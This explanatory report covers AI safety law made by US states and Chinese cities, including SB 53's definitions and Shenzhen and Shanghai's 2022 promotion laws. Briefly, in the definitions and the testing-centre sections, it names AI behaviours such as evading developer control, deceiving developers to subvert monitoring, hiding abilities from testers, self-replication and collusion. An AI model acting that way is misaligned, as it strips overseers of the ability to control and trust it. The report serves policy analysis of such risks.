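# AI safety rules and testing centres made by states, provinces and cities

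## Why states, provinces and cities make AI rules

Governments below the national level make many of the binding rules on artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful general-purpose AI models, though the US Congress has not. In China, the legislatures of Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted AI laws in 2022, and provincial and city offices do much of the daily supervision of AI services. Most of these governments also spend public money to attract AI companies, so the same lawmakers often decide both what safety rules a company must follow and what to offer it to stay.

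American governors usually say they are acting on AI because the federal government has not. When Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in September 2025, he cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. JB Pritzker of Illinois said in July 2026 that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members of Congress more open to regulating AI development by that September, but saw no quick path to a law. State legislators of both parties have kept introducing bills, and the number is still rising, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

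### What a US state may regulate

The federal government has only the powers that the US Constitution lists, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states and the people. The states' powers include the "police power", which is the general power to govern, including the power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. The Supreme Court defended this division in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. The government's lawyers had argued that guns in school zones harm the national economy. According to Justia's *Federal Police Power*, the Court replied that such reasoning would give Congress the kind of general police power that belongs to the states.

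A state legislature needs no permission from Congress to regulate AI for safety. Congress must base its own AI law on a power listed in the Constitution, but its power over interstate commerce would almost certainly be enough for software sold across the country.

Congress can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress, divides preemption into express and implied forms. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not legislate on some subject. It is implied when judges infer the same intent from a statute's structure and purpose, which can happen in two ways. Federal regulation may be so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate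 in the field, as with nuclear safety. Or a state law may conflict with a federal one, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if Congress set a national ceiling on what AI developers must disclose, a state law requiring more could be preempted as an obstacle even if every company could easily comply with it.

Judges sometimes presume that federal law does not override the states' historic police powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. It is uncertain how much this presumption would protect a state AI law. Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed on whether it still holds when a federal statute contains an express preemption clause. The policy debate over preemption is older than AI. Supporters of preemption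 want uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents value experimentation and think that state governments answer more directly to voters.

Courts read the Constitution's grant of commerce power to Congress as an implied limit on state laws, even when Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that some state AI laws may breach it, because AI development is tied to interstate commerce far more closely than older technologies were. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, makes that argument harder to sustain, because it upheld a California law restricting pork sales although most of the affected farms were in other states.

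Congress could preempt the state frontier laws but has not yet done so. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would preempt them for three years. A December 2025 executive order directs federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, but Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) calls the success of that effort far from certain.

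### What a US city may do

Cities are in a weaker position than states because the US Constitution reserves no powers to them. A city has only the authority its state grants. Many states grant "home rule", a general authority to legislate on local affairs without asking the state legislature each time. New York City, for example, has its own law requiring audits of some hiring software. But a state can withdraw its cities' authority over a subject, and two of the three states with frontier laws have done so.

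California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, therefore cannot write its own version. The clause does not cover ordinances on other AI questions. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* goes further, because Section 35 makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state and withdraws home-rule authority over it. State legislators who resist federal preemption have thus preempted their own cities.

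### How Chinese local legislatures work

China is a unitary state, so its provinces and cities have no reserved powers comparable to those of US states. Their powers come from national law, chiefly the Legislation Law, which NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes as having "semi-constitutional status". Each province and large city has a people's congress, and a standing committee that legislates between the congress's sessions. Their statutes, called local regulations, rank below national laws and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. A governor's or mayor's administration can also issue rules, but these rank lower still and cannot impose new obligations without a basis in higher law. A city that wants to put a new duty on AI companies will generally need its congress to legislate, or a national or provincial law that provides a basis for the duty.

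How much a local congress may do depends on the kind of place, as the official English text of National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out:

| Place | What its congress may regulate | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Province, or a municipality directly under the central government, such as Shanghai | Matters suited to local conditions and needs | No conflict with national laws or administrative regulations |
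| Ordinary large city ("city divided into districts") | Matters such as urban and rural development, ecological conservation, historic preservation and community-level governance | Also no conflict with provincial regulations; the provincial standing committee must approve each regulation |
| Special economic zone, such as Shenzhen | Matters within the national legislature's authorisation, including adaptations of higher laws | The adaptations apply only inside the zone |

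Ordinary cities actively legislate within these limits. China Daily's *More than 5,000 new regulations enacted at local level in 10 years* (2025) counts 323 of them with legislative power. Special economic zones, which the central government set aside for economic experiments, have more freedom. When Shenzhen's congress uses its authorisation to adapt a national law or regulation, the adapted version prevails in the zone, whereas a conflicting clause in an ordinary city's regulation would be invalid. Shanghai has ordinary provincial-level powers across the city and a separate authorisation to legislate for the Pudong New Area district.

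In China, only national law can govern certain subjects, such as crimes and punishments, new taxes and the basic civil system, so a local congress cannot make it a crime to release an unsafe model. On most other subjects, it may legislate before the national government does, which made early local AI laws possible. Once a national law or administrative regulation takes effect, any local provision that contravenes it is void, and the local congress must amend or repeal it. In principle, local regulations should also not repeat what higher laws already cover. As national AI rules accumulate, they leave less room for separate local safety duties but do not restrict local subsidies and test sites in the same way. That may be part of why Chinese local AI laws lean towards promoting the industry. Another possible reason is Article 4 of the Legislation Law, which requires all legislation to keep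 economic development as its "central task".

### Promotion laws and safety rules

A promotion law is a statute whose main purpose is to grow the local AI industry. A safety rule is a single binding duty on an AI developer or user that is meant to prevent harm. A promotion law can contain safety rules.

Most chapters of Shenzhen's 2022 law, which CSET translated as *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen*, concern research, infrastructure and new uses for AI. The law also lists "secure and controllable" among its governing principles, requires city departments to supervise AI by category and grade, and devotes a full chapter to governance. SB 53 also combines promotion and regulation, but it mainly sets duties for developers. Its promotional part creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing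 power for research and innovation. The legislature made the CalCompute section, but not the duties on developers, conditional on later funding.

Mixing industrial and safety goals has led to two opposed claims. One is that industrial goals crowd out safety, because a government competing for AI companies will weaken, delay or fail to enforce the rules those companies dislike. The narrowing of SB 53 may be an example. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes made to address opposition removed a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

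The other claim is that industrial goals advance safety. Customers and investors want AI they can trust, so a government that hopes to keep its AI industry has reason to demand evidence of safety and to pay for the laboratories and computers needed to produce it. The legislative findings in SB 53 come close to this view, linking transparency to competition and public trust.

### The terms the US frontier laws share

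AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as based on disclosure, safety plans and incident reports. The three laws use nearly the same definitions. California's law came first. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's original act used a different test for which models it covered, including a minimum computing cost of $100 million, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that test with California's language. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to the other two.

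A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Running nonstop, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

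Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's models at the time fell below the computing threshold, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than comparable American models. More efficient training could also allow more capable models to stay below the same threshold. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

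The heaviest duties fall on **large frontier developers**, which are developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich parent company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But funding and capability don't count, so a start-up with billions in investment and few sales would not have these duties, however powerful its model.

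A **frontier AI framework** is a document in which a large frontier developer sets out how it assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risk. The developer must publish the framework and can face a civil penalty for not following it, so the state judges the developer largely by a standard the developer wrote.

**Catastrophic risk** has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

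- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, falls in share prices, and risks from information already publicly available in similar form.

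A **critical safety incident** is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. There are four kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt.

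### From a vote to a result

A statute can be in force for years without changing what any company does. There are five stages between a legislature's vote and a settled result, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Law adopted. The text is final, though it may not yet bind anyone. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on January 1, 2027.
2. Responsible body set up. California gave incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, Illinois to its emergency management agency, and New York to a new office in its financial regulator. A name in a statute is not enough here; the body needs staff and a working way to receive reports.
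3. Companies checked. Someone outside the company examines whether it has done what the law requires, for instance through a third-party audit. In China the main check is filing, the procedure by which regulators assess and register a public generative AI service before launch.
4. Penalty or suit. An authority imposes a fine, orders a service to stop or goes to court. Under all three US frontier laws, the main civil penalties require a lawsuit by the state attorney general.
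5. Final outcome. The case ends in a judgment, a settlement, a paid fine or a dismissal.

Cases do not always pass through these stages in order, since an attorney general can sue a company that no agency ever inspected. A lack of penalties may mean that companies are complying or that nobody has checked, and only evidence of checks can show which.

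## The 2022 AI promotion laws of Shenzhen and Shanghai

Shenzhen's legislative standing committee passed an AI law on August 30, 2022, and Shanghai's passed one on September 22. Shanghai's law took effect first, on October 1, followed by Shenzhen's on November 1. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November, so the drafters in both cities had other products in mind, such as medical devices, robots, drones and self-driving cars. Neither law has any rule aimed at training very large models.

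Both cities wanted to lead the AI industry. Shanghai had issued its first AI guideline in 2017 and 22 support measures in 2018, according to China Daily's *Key policies give Shanghai AI advantage* (2026). Asia News Network's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (2022) reported that the city's 2022 law was the first on AI from a provincial-level legislature. Shenzhen acted partly on instructions from the central government, which told the city in an October 2020 plan to take the lead in exploring AI, self-driving vehicles and other new fields. In the official explanation of Shenzhen's law, translated by CSET, the drafters describe their approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation". They also note that China had no national law on the AI industry.

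### How the articles divide

Shenzhen's law has 73 articles. The *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, 2022) has 72. The table puts each article in only one group. An article counts as a safety duty if any part of it obliges companies or other users of AI to prevent harm. It counts as an oversight arrangement if its main subject is how officials, experts or industry bodies should watch over AI, and as permission to experiment if it opens or eases trials of AI products. Promotion covers money, land, data, computing power, staff, standards, statistics, government purchasing and publicity. The general provisions cover purposes, definitions, planning and the division of work among departments.

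| Kind of article | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 51 | 54 |
| Permission to experiment | 2 (Articles 44 and 46) | 3 (Articles 43, 44 and 50) |
| Safety duties on companies and other users | 4 (Articles 33, 69, 71 and 72) | 4 (Articles 67 to 70) |
| Oversight arrangements | 8 (Articles 10, 63 to 68, and 70) | 3 (Articles 64 to 66) |
| General provisions | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 73 | 72 |

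About 70% of the articles in Shenzhen's law and 75% of those in Shanghai's promote AI, though some could be classified either way. Shenzhen's Article 36 tells the city to promote platforms that test AI products for safety and reliability. It counts here as promotion because it offers companies a service they don't have to use. Shanghai's Article 65 counts as oversight, although it also encourages trials and lenient enforcement. Reclassifying articles like these would change the figures by a few percentage points and leave promotion far ahead.

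Counting the articles is a poor way to judge their force. Many of the promotional ones only "encourage" or "support" something, so the safety clauses aren't the only vague ones. It matters more which department is in charge. In both cities, the lead department for AI is also responsible for industrial growth. In Shenzhen this is the Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, and in Shanghai it is the Commission of Economy and Informatization. The Shenzhen bureau also receives public reports of violations and does the daily work of the planned ethics committee. Such a department knows the companies and the technology well, but its main job is to expand the industry.

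### Shenzhen's risk tiers and trial rule

Article 66 of the Shenzhen law requires city departments to supervise AI applications differently according to their risk, their setting and how widely their effects are felt. High-risk applications require advance assessment and risk warnings, while medium- and low-risk ones need advance disclosure and later tracking. The article does not define the tiers, name the department that should carry out the assessments or describe what a company must disclose. It leaves these details to separate measures that the city government was to write.

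When the law passed, the government planned to define the three levels, according to South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub with special guideline*. Four years later, there is no clear public sign that it has. *深圳发布2026年度立法工作计划及重大行政决策事项目录* (樊, 2026), a city newspaper's report on Shenzhen's legislative plan for 2026, lists nine scheduled government rules on subjects such as gas pipelines, public data and greenways. None is about AI risk. The plan also holds 18 rules in reserve, and the newspaper did not give their subjects, so they may include one that defines the levels. The city could also have defined them in a less formal document.

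The missing definitions affect the best-known clause in the law, Article 44, which lets companies try out some AI products before China has standards for them. A new kind of product can get stuck because there is no national or local standard to test it against. Article 44 lets the company borrow an international one. It allows tests, experiments and pilot projects if the product meets four conditions:

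- it is low-risk;
- no national or local standard for it exists yet;
- it meets advanced international product standards or specifications;
- it lies outside the areas of national security, the public interest and citizens' personal safety.

The article has no application procedure, no deadline, no duty to report accidents and no designated office to decide whether a product qualifies. It is looser than a regulatory sandbox, where a supervisor watches the trial, but also less useful to a careful company. Without an official definition of "low-risk", a developer has to judge its own product and hope the authorities agree, with no promise of protection if they don't. The gap that leaves high-risk products without a defined assessment therefore also weakens the part of the law meant to help business. This fits poorly with the idea that Shenzhen neglected the tiers simply to please its companies,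 since at least some of them would gain from having the rules.

### The medical fast track that Shenzhen dropped

Shenzhen took more than a year to turn its draft into law. City policymakers sent it to the local congress on June 28, 2021. The congress published the text for comment from July 14 to July 30, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The draft included the phrase "inclusive and prudent supervision", which remains in Article 10 of the final law. Officials in China often use it to describe a light approach to new industries in their early stages.

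The draft emphasised speed more than the final text did. Koty's *Artificial Intelligence in China* described a plan to shorten the approval of AI products and services, along with a risk management system that emphasised trial and use. The draft gave special attention to healthcare. It encouraged, but did not require, hospitals and other medical institutions to set up streamlined reviews for approving tests of AI products, and it allowed them to run limited tests of low-risk products.

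Before passing the law, the legislature deleted the fast-track medical review, which would have changed how hospitals decide whether to test a product at all. The South China Morning Post reported that the final version "simply encourages" medical institutions to adopt AI tools, but Article 46 does slightly more. It also encourages hospitals to recognise one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials, which would spare companies from repeating the review at each hospital, and allows the use of inspection reports from outside laboratories that national authorities have recognised. These clauses save time on paperwork.

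The deletion is slight evidence against crowding out, because a legislature with strong industrial aims removed a benefit for industry in a field where mistakes can injure people. The evidence would be stronger if we knew why. The legislature may have been concerned for patients, or it may have wanted to avoid intruding on the national drug regulator's authority.

In June 2025, three years after Shenzhen's 2022 law, China's central government issued opinions on reform in the city. Shenzhen is to develop a mechanism for admitting and using AI-assisted medical devices, according to MLex's *AI medical device mechanism, public data highlighted in reforms in China's Shenzhen* (2025). The plan includes rules and standards for collecting and sharing data.

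### Shanghai's list of high-risk products

Shanghai put its main risk rules into Article 65. High-risk AI products and services are to be listed and must undergo a compliance review of whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. For low- and medium-risk products, the article prescribes disclosure beforehand and control afterwards, "so as to promote their trial application". The city is also to explore regulatory sandboxes.

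On paper, Shanghai's approach is both stricter and more permissive than Shenzhen's. It seems a product could fail Shanghai's compliance review, whereas Shenzhen's "assessment and risk warning" might lead only to advice. But Shanghai encourages trials of medium-risk products as well as low-risk ones, without requiring them to meet an international standard or excluding those that affect people's personal safety.

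Here too the law leaves the procedures to the city government, and it is unclear whether the list exists. In July 2026, 看看新闻Knews' *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), a Shanghai broadcaster's report on the city's AI governance, still presented the high-risk list as a provision of the 2022 law and mentioned no published version. Article 9 similarly asks departments only to "explore" a negative list for AI research and applications, meaning a list of what developers may not do, with everything else allowed.

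The same broadcaster did report that Mosu Space, an incubator for companies that build large AI models, had set up the city's first walk-in centre for compliance advice. It helps companies with matters from data security to registering their algorithms. Here industrial policy supports safety rules, at least modestly, because a start-up that understands the rules is more likely to follow them. But those rules are mostly national, so the centre does not fill the gap in Shanghai's own law.

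### Minor violations that go unpunished

The last paragraph of Article 65 allows, but does not require, city departments to list minor violations in AI development that they will not punish. Officials would respond to these violations with criticism, guidance or a meeting with the company. Departments must draw up the lists in accordance with the law.

Shanghai had this policy before its 2022 AI law. *Exemptions from fines improve business environment in Shanghai* (Zhou, 2019) reported that by 2019 the city had a list of 34 types of minor market violation and had already waived fines in more than 600 cases. City officials presented the policy as help for innovative businesses in particular.

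In March 2023, six months after the AI law passed, the department that leads on AI issued its own list of minor violations that it would not punish. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济和信息化领域轻微违法行为依法不予行政处罚清单* (2023) runs from May 2023 to May 2028, and none of its seven items is about AI. Three concern radio equipment, three concern controlled chemicals and one concerns using more electricity than a contract allows. Other departments, such as the cyberspace office or the market regulator, could have made AI lists of their own, but the lead department did not use its power to do so in this document.

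The 2023 list shows how narrow this kind of leniency can be. Someone who uses a radio frequency without a licence escapes punishment only if it is a first offence, they correct it promptly, it has caused no harmful interference and earned no illegal income, and they dismantle and destroy the equipment. All seven items require prompt correction or an early halt, and no resulting harm. If an AI list followed the same pattern, it would cover late paperwork more easily than a dangerous product. However, harm from AI can be hard to see. A hiring tool that disadvantages older applicants may look harmless for years, whereas a radio that interferes with air traffic soon draws complaints.

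### The two ethics committees

Both laws require the city to set up an ethics committee. They give the two committees rather different work.

Shenzhen's committee is to write ethics and safety norms for AI, study how data and algorithms affect people's rights and jobs, publish guidelines and examples of good practice, and "assess and supervise" whether local companies follow the norms. The power to supervise could be important, but the law gives the committee no way to compel a company to answer it or to punish one that doesn't comply. Shanghai's committee is made up of experts and has a more advisory role. It prepares ethical guidelines, advises government departments and encourages companies to set up their own safeguards. It also assesses the potential risks of AI in key areas such as health and public safety, a task that Shenzhen's law does not explicitly give its committee.

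No clear public record shows that either committee has started work, though one or both may exist without much publicity. Shanghai already had related bodies before it passed the law. *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2019) describes one of them. Another, the expert committee on AI strategy, met in February 2022 with a vice mayor present, seven months before Article 7 of the law required the city to have one. So at least one of the committees promised in the law was working from the start, and it advises on developing the industry.

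Ethics review may now reach the cities through the national government instead. *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (姜, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the national industry ministry was organising AI ethics review and related services in several cities. Article 65 of Shenzhen's law already has the city create its committee "in accordance with the relevant national regulations". If the city was waiting for those regulations, it would have had a reason to delay creating the committee.

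### A hospital imaging tool in each city

Suppose a company has built a program that marks suspected tumours on chest scans and wants a hospital to try it on patients. No Chinese standard covers the program yet, but it meets an advanced international one.

The exclusions in Shenzhen's Article 44 plausibly rule out this company's trial, though the article otherwise seems to fit it. The article does not apply where citizens' personal safety is involved, and a missed tumour can kill a patient. Even if officials read that phrase more narrowly, the company would have to show that the program is low-risk, without an official definition to rely on. If the program counts as high-risk, Article 66 calls for an assessment in advance, but the company can't tell from the law where to apply for one.

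The company would have a much stronger case for "low-risk" if it ran the program only on old scans, after doctors had finished treating those patients, because mistakes could not then affect anyone's care. Under Article 33, a hospital would probably have to remove identifying details before handing over the scans. For a trial on current patients, the company would instead rely on Article 46, which encourages but does not require one participating hospital to accept another's ethical approval of the trial.

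In Shanghai, the company's program would face a compliance review if it is on the high-risk list. Otherwise, the company would disclose what it is doing and the authorities would exercise control afterwards. Without a published list, the company cannot tell which applies. It could reasonably ask the ethics committee, because assessing risks to health is one of the committee's tasks.

Shanghai does offer this company more practical help. Under Article 45, the city is to guide makers of AI medical devices through registration, support their entry into the special national procedure for innovative devices, and explore how hospitals might charge for using the devices. Article 50 also provides for trials of new policies in the Pudong New Area. It mentions the commercial operation of connected vehicles and the testing and operation of drones, but only research and development for medical devices.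 The trials must follow national rules.

A trial on patients would therefore depend mainly on China's national rules for medical devices and clinical trials, whichever city the company chose. The local laws might make the process quicker or cheaper, but neither gives the company a clear right to skip a step or adds a local safety check that it could go through today.

### What happens to a company that breaks the rules

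Neither law sets a fine or any other penalty of its own. Shenzhen's law refers to other laws in one place, and Shanghai's has no penalty clause.

| Clause | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, Article 33 | Remove identifying details from personal data before giving it to others | None in the law |
| Shenzhen, Article 69 | Put ethics and safety norms into staff codes and training | None in the law |
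| Shenzhen, Article 71 | Explain algorithms used in public decisions, or in business that affects the public interest | None in the law |
| Shenzhen, Article 72, opening paragraph | Review ethics and assess possible harm | None in the law |
| Shenzhen, Article 72, list of bans | Seven bans, including threats to national security, invasion of privacy, harm to health and discrimination | Refers to the Civil Code and to laws on national security, personal information and consumer protection |
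| Shanghai, Article 67 | Six bans, on similar subjects | None in the law, and no reference to penalties elsewhere |
| Shanghai, Article 68 | Safeguards for face recognition and other biometric services | None in the law; the cyberspace office and other departments supervise |
| Shanghai, Article 69 | No discriminatory conditions when AI helps to hire, promote or manage workers | None in the law |
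| Shanghai, Article 70 | Alternatives to AI-based public services for elderly, disabled and other users who need them | None in the law |

The oversight articles apply to the government, so they carry no penalty for companies. Article 64 of the Shanghai law requires departments to inspect the security of AI applications "in accordance with the law", so an inspector who finds a problem needs a different statute to act on it.

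The penalty sentence in Shenzhen's Article 72 covers violations of "the preceding paragraph", which lists the bans. The duty to assess risks comes one paragraph earlier. A company that sells a harmful product can therefore be punished under national law, but one that never assesses the risks seems to face no penalty under this article. Companies also do not have to send the assessment to anyone. The bans mostly repeat what national law already prohibited, so the duties without a penalty are the ones the city added itself.

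Chinese local regulations may create fines. Under Shanghai's own rules, an organisation that draws more power than its contract allows and refuses to stop can be fined between 1,000 and 10,000 yuan, according to the list from 上海市经济和信息化委员会. The AI law sets no comparable city fine for a company that breaks one of its bans, so this omission was a choice.

Officials in these cities regulate AI companies through national law and national campaigns rather than the local promotion laws. In the six weeks to late June 2026, Shanghai's internet regulator had 17 large platforms remove or block millions of items of illegal AI-related content, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026).

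### Later measures in the two cities

Since 2022 both cities have set deadlines and targets for their promotional goals and funded them. Shenzhen had over 1,300 AI-related enterprises when its law passed, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022). An action plan of March 2025, which the technology news site Laoyaoba republished, sets a target of more than 3,000 by 2026, including at least ten worth over a billion dollars. The plan's long list of technical goals includes making large models more trustworthy and reliable. Shanghai's five-year plans, issued in August 2026, include AI among the industrial clusters that the city wants to build to a trillion yuan, according to 人民网's *简报丨布局未来！上海连发多份AI相关“十五五”规划* (2026). Both cities also have large public investment funds for the industry.

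Shenzhen's legislative agenda for 2026 includes a new law to promote brain-computer interfaces and a revision of the city's law on small and medium-sized businesses. Lawmakers have passed the revision, which takes effect on November 1, 2026, exactly four years after the AI law did. *力挺人工智能“一人公司”社区发展！深圳修法护航中小企业* (王, 2026), an article in a regional newspaper, describes the revision's AI section. The city will support communities of "one-person companies", which their founders run largely with AI, and will offer them computing power, data, and legal and tax advice. Small companies also get priority for testing AI in real settings when bids are otherwise equal.

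The revised law may affect safety more through its general rules on inspections. Officials must set the number of on-site checks according to a company's credit record and risk of breaking the law, and combine separate checks where they can. A company that thinks officials from another place are enforcing the law against it improperly can report this to the Shenzhen authorities, who must raise the matter with those officials if their conduct is clearly unlawful. These rules apply to small businesses in general and address a real complaint about arbitrary raids and fines. Matching inspections to risk, as the 2022 law intended, could direct attention to the most dangerous AI products. But officials still have no published AI risk tiers, and a young company with a clean record and a risky product might be inspected very rarely.

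The promotional parts of each law have moved ahead, while much of the safety part has stalled. This is consistent with promotion crowding out safety, but there are other possible explanations. In 2023 the national government began to regulate generative AI directly, which gave the cities less reason to finish their own risk systems. The stalled rules also include some that companies wanted, such as a definition of low-risk products, so neglect may explain as much of the delay as deliberate favour towards companies does.

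Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, opened a draft AI regulation for public comment in September 2026, according to *构建人工智能发展制度框架 广东这份法规等你提意见* (陈, 2026). A month later, *AI立法地方探路* (瞭望, 2026), an article in the state-run magazine Outlook, presented such local laws as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking rules on AI safety. A provincial law could give Shenzhen the duties and definitions that the city's own government has not supplied, unless the city uses its powers as a special economic zone to adapt them.

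## Testing centres backed by Chinese cities

Shanghai has no clear public list of high-risk AI products, but a city-backed laboratory has published detailed tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Beijing's city government supervises an institute that does similar work. Neither centre is known to have the power to keep a model off the market.

These centres matter beyond their own cities because China has not given AI testing to a single national agency. Several institutions instead belong to a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the arrangement let the government avoid choosing between rival institutions. Two members,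 Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT (a think tank within the national industry ministry), test AI systems for risks.

### Who runs the centres

Shanghai AI Laboratory has had ties to industry from the start. Gong Zheng, then the city's acting mayor, unveiled it in July 2020 at a ceremony where companies and officials signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The laboratory says in its recruitment material that it aims to advance basic theory and to have an impact on industry, healthcare and education. It develops its own large models, the Intern series. A Shanghai Municipal Government brochure lists the laboratory among the city's "industry platforms", next to an Amazon research institute.

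LabIndex's *PJLab*, an online directory entry, estimates the laboratory's budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan a year but gives no source. The entry also names two Shanghai universities and the AI company SenseTime as founding partners, and describes heavy subsidies from the city's AI investment fund. If the budget estimate is even roughly right, safety testing is probably a small part of the laboratory's work.

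The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a narrower purpose. Its founding dean, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He also directs a Beijing laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment" (keeping AI that is more capable than people under control), according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, so in Beijing, too, the department responsible for industrial growth oversees safety work.

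In February 2026 the institute's researchers published a set of tests for severe risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as both an evaluation and a governance framework. Twenty of the paper's 21 authors list the institute as an affiliation, but only one lists it alone, so the institute seems to share most of its researchers with other organisations, chiefly the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

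Beijing also has the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed body that develops and tests models. LabIndex lists the academy's FlagEval benchmarks alongside its models for images, robots and brain research.

Shanghai hosts a humanoid robotics innovation centre that the national and local governments set up together. The city's brochure promotes the centre in the same list of industry platforms, but the listing doesn't show what safety tests it runs.

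Self-driving cars have stricter entry rules than chatbots or robots. Shanghai opened a closed test course in its Jiading district in 2016. Under national rules from 2021, before trying an automated car on public roads, a company must test it in a closed area and submit a report from an approved testing body. Shenzhen's 2022 law on smart vehicles allows the sale only of models on a national or city list of approved products.

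### Performance tests and danger tests

Much AI testing measures quality, such as how accurately a model answers questions or how reliably a robot picks up a box, and a company can advertise a good result. Tests for dangerous behaviour measure things a company would usually rather not advertise, such as how well a model can break into a computer network or mislead the person supervising it.

The two kinds of test overlap. A model that finds security holes is useful to both a bank's security team and a criminal, so a high score can be good or bad. Invented answers matter in both kinds of test because they make a product worse and can hurt someone who relies on them. China's authorities began building a national safety benchmark for large models in 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the benchmark would address data leaks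 and invented answers. A model could do well on both and still be good at helping someone attack a power grid.

A city that pays for "AI testing" may therefore be paying mainly for quality control. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on severe risks, by contrast, mostly measures abilities and tendencies that could cause large-scale harm.

### The laboratory's risk framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The two organisations have since updated it to version 1.5, which appears in the reference list of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The framework is a voluntary guide, unlike the frameworks that US state laws require from large developers.

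A separate technical report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the framework to real models. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception, including hiding abilities from testers;
- uncontrolled AI research and development, where a model secretly pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended;
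- self-replication, where a model copies itself to other machines without human supervision;
- collusion between AI systems.

For each area, the researchers consider where a model will run, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can write attack code is less worrying in a sealed test network than when a criminal gang uses it on the open internet.

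The framework has two thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be released normally with monitoring. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

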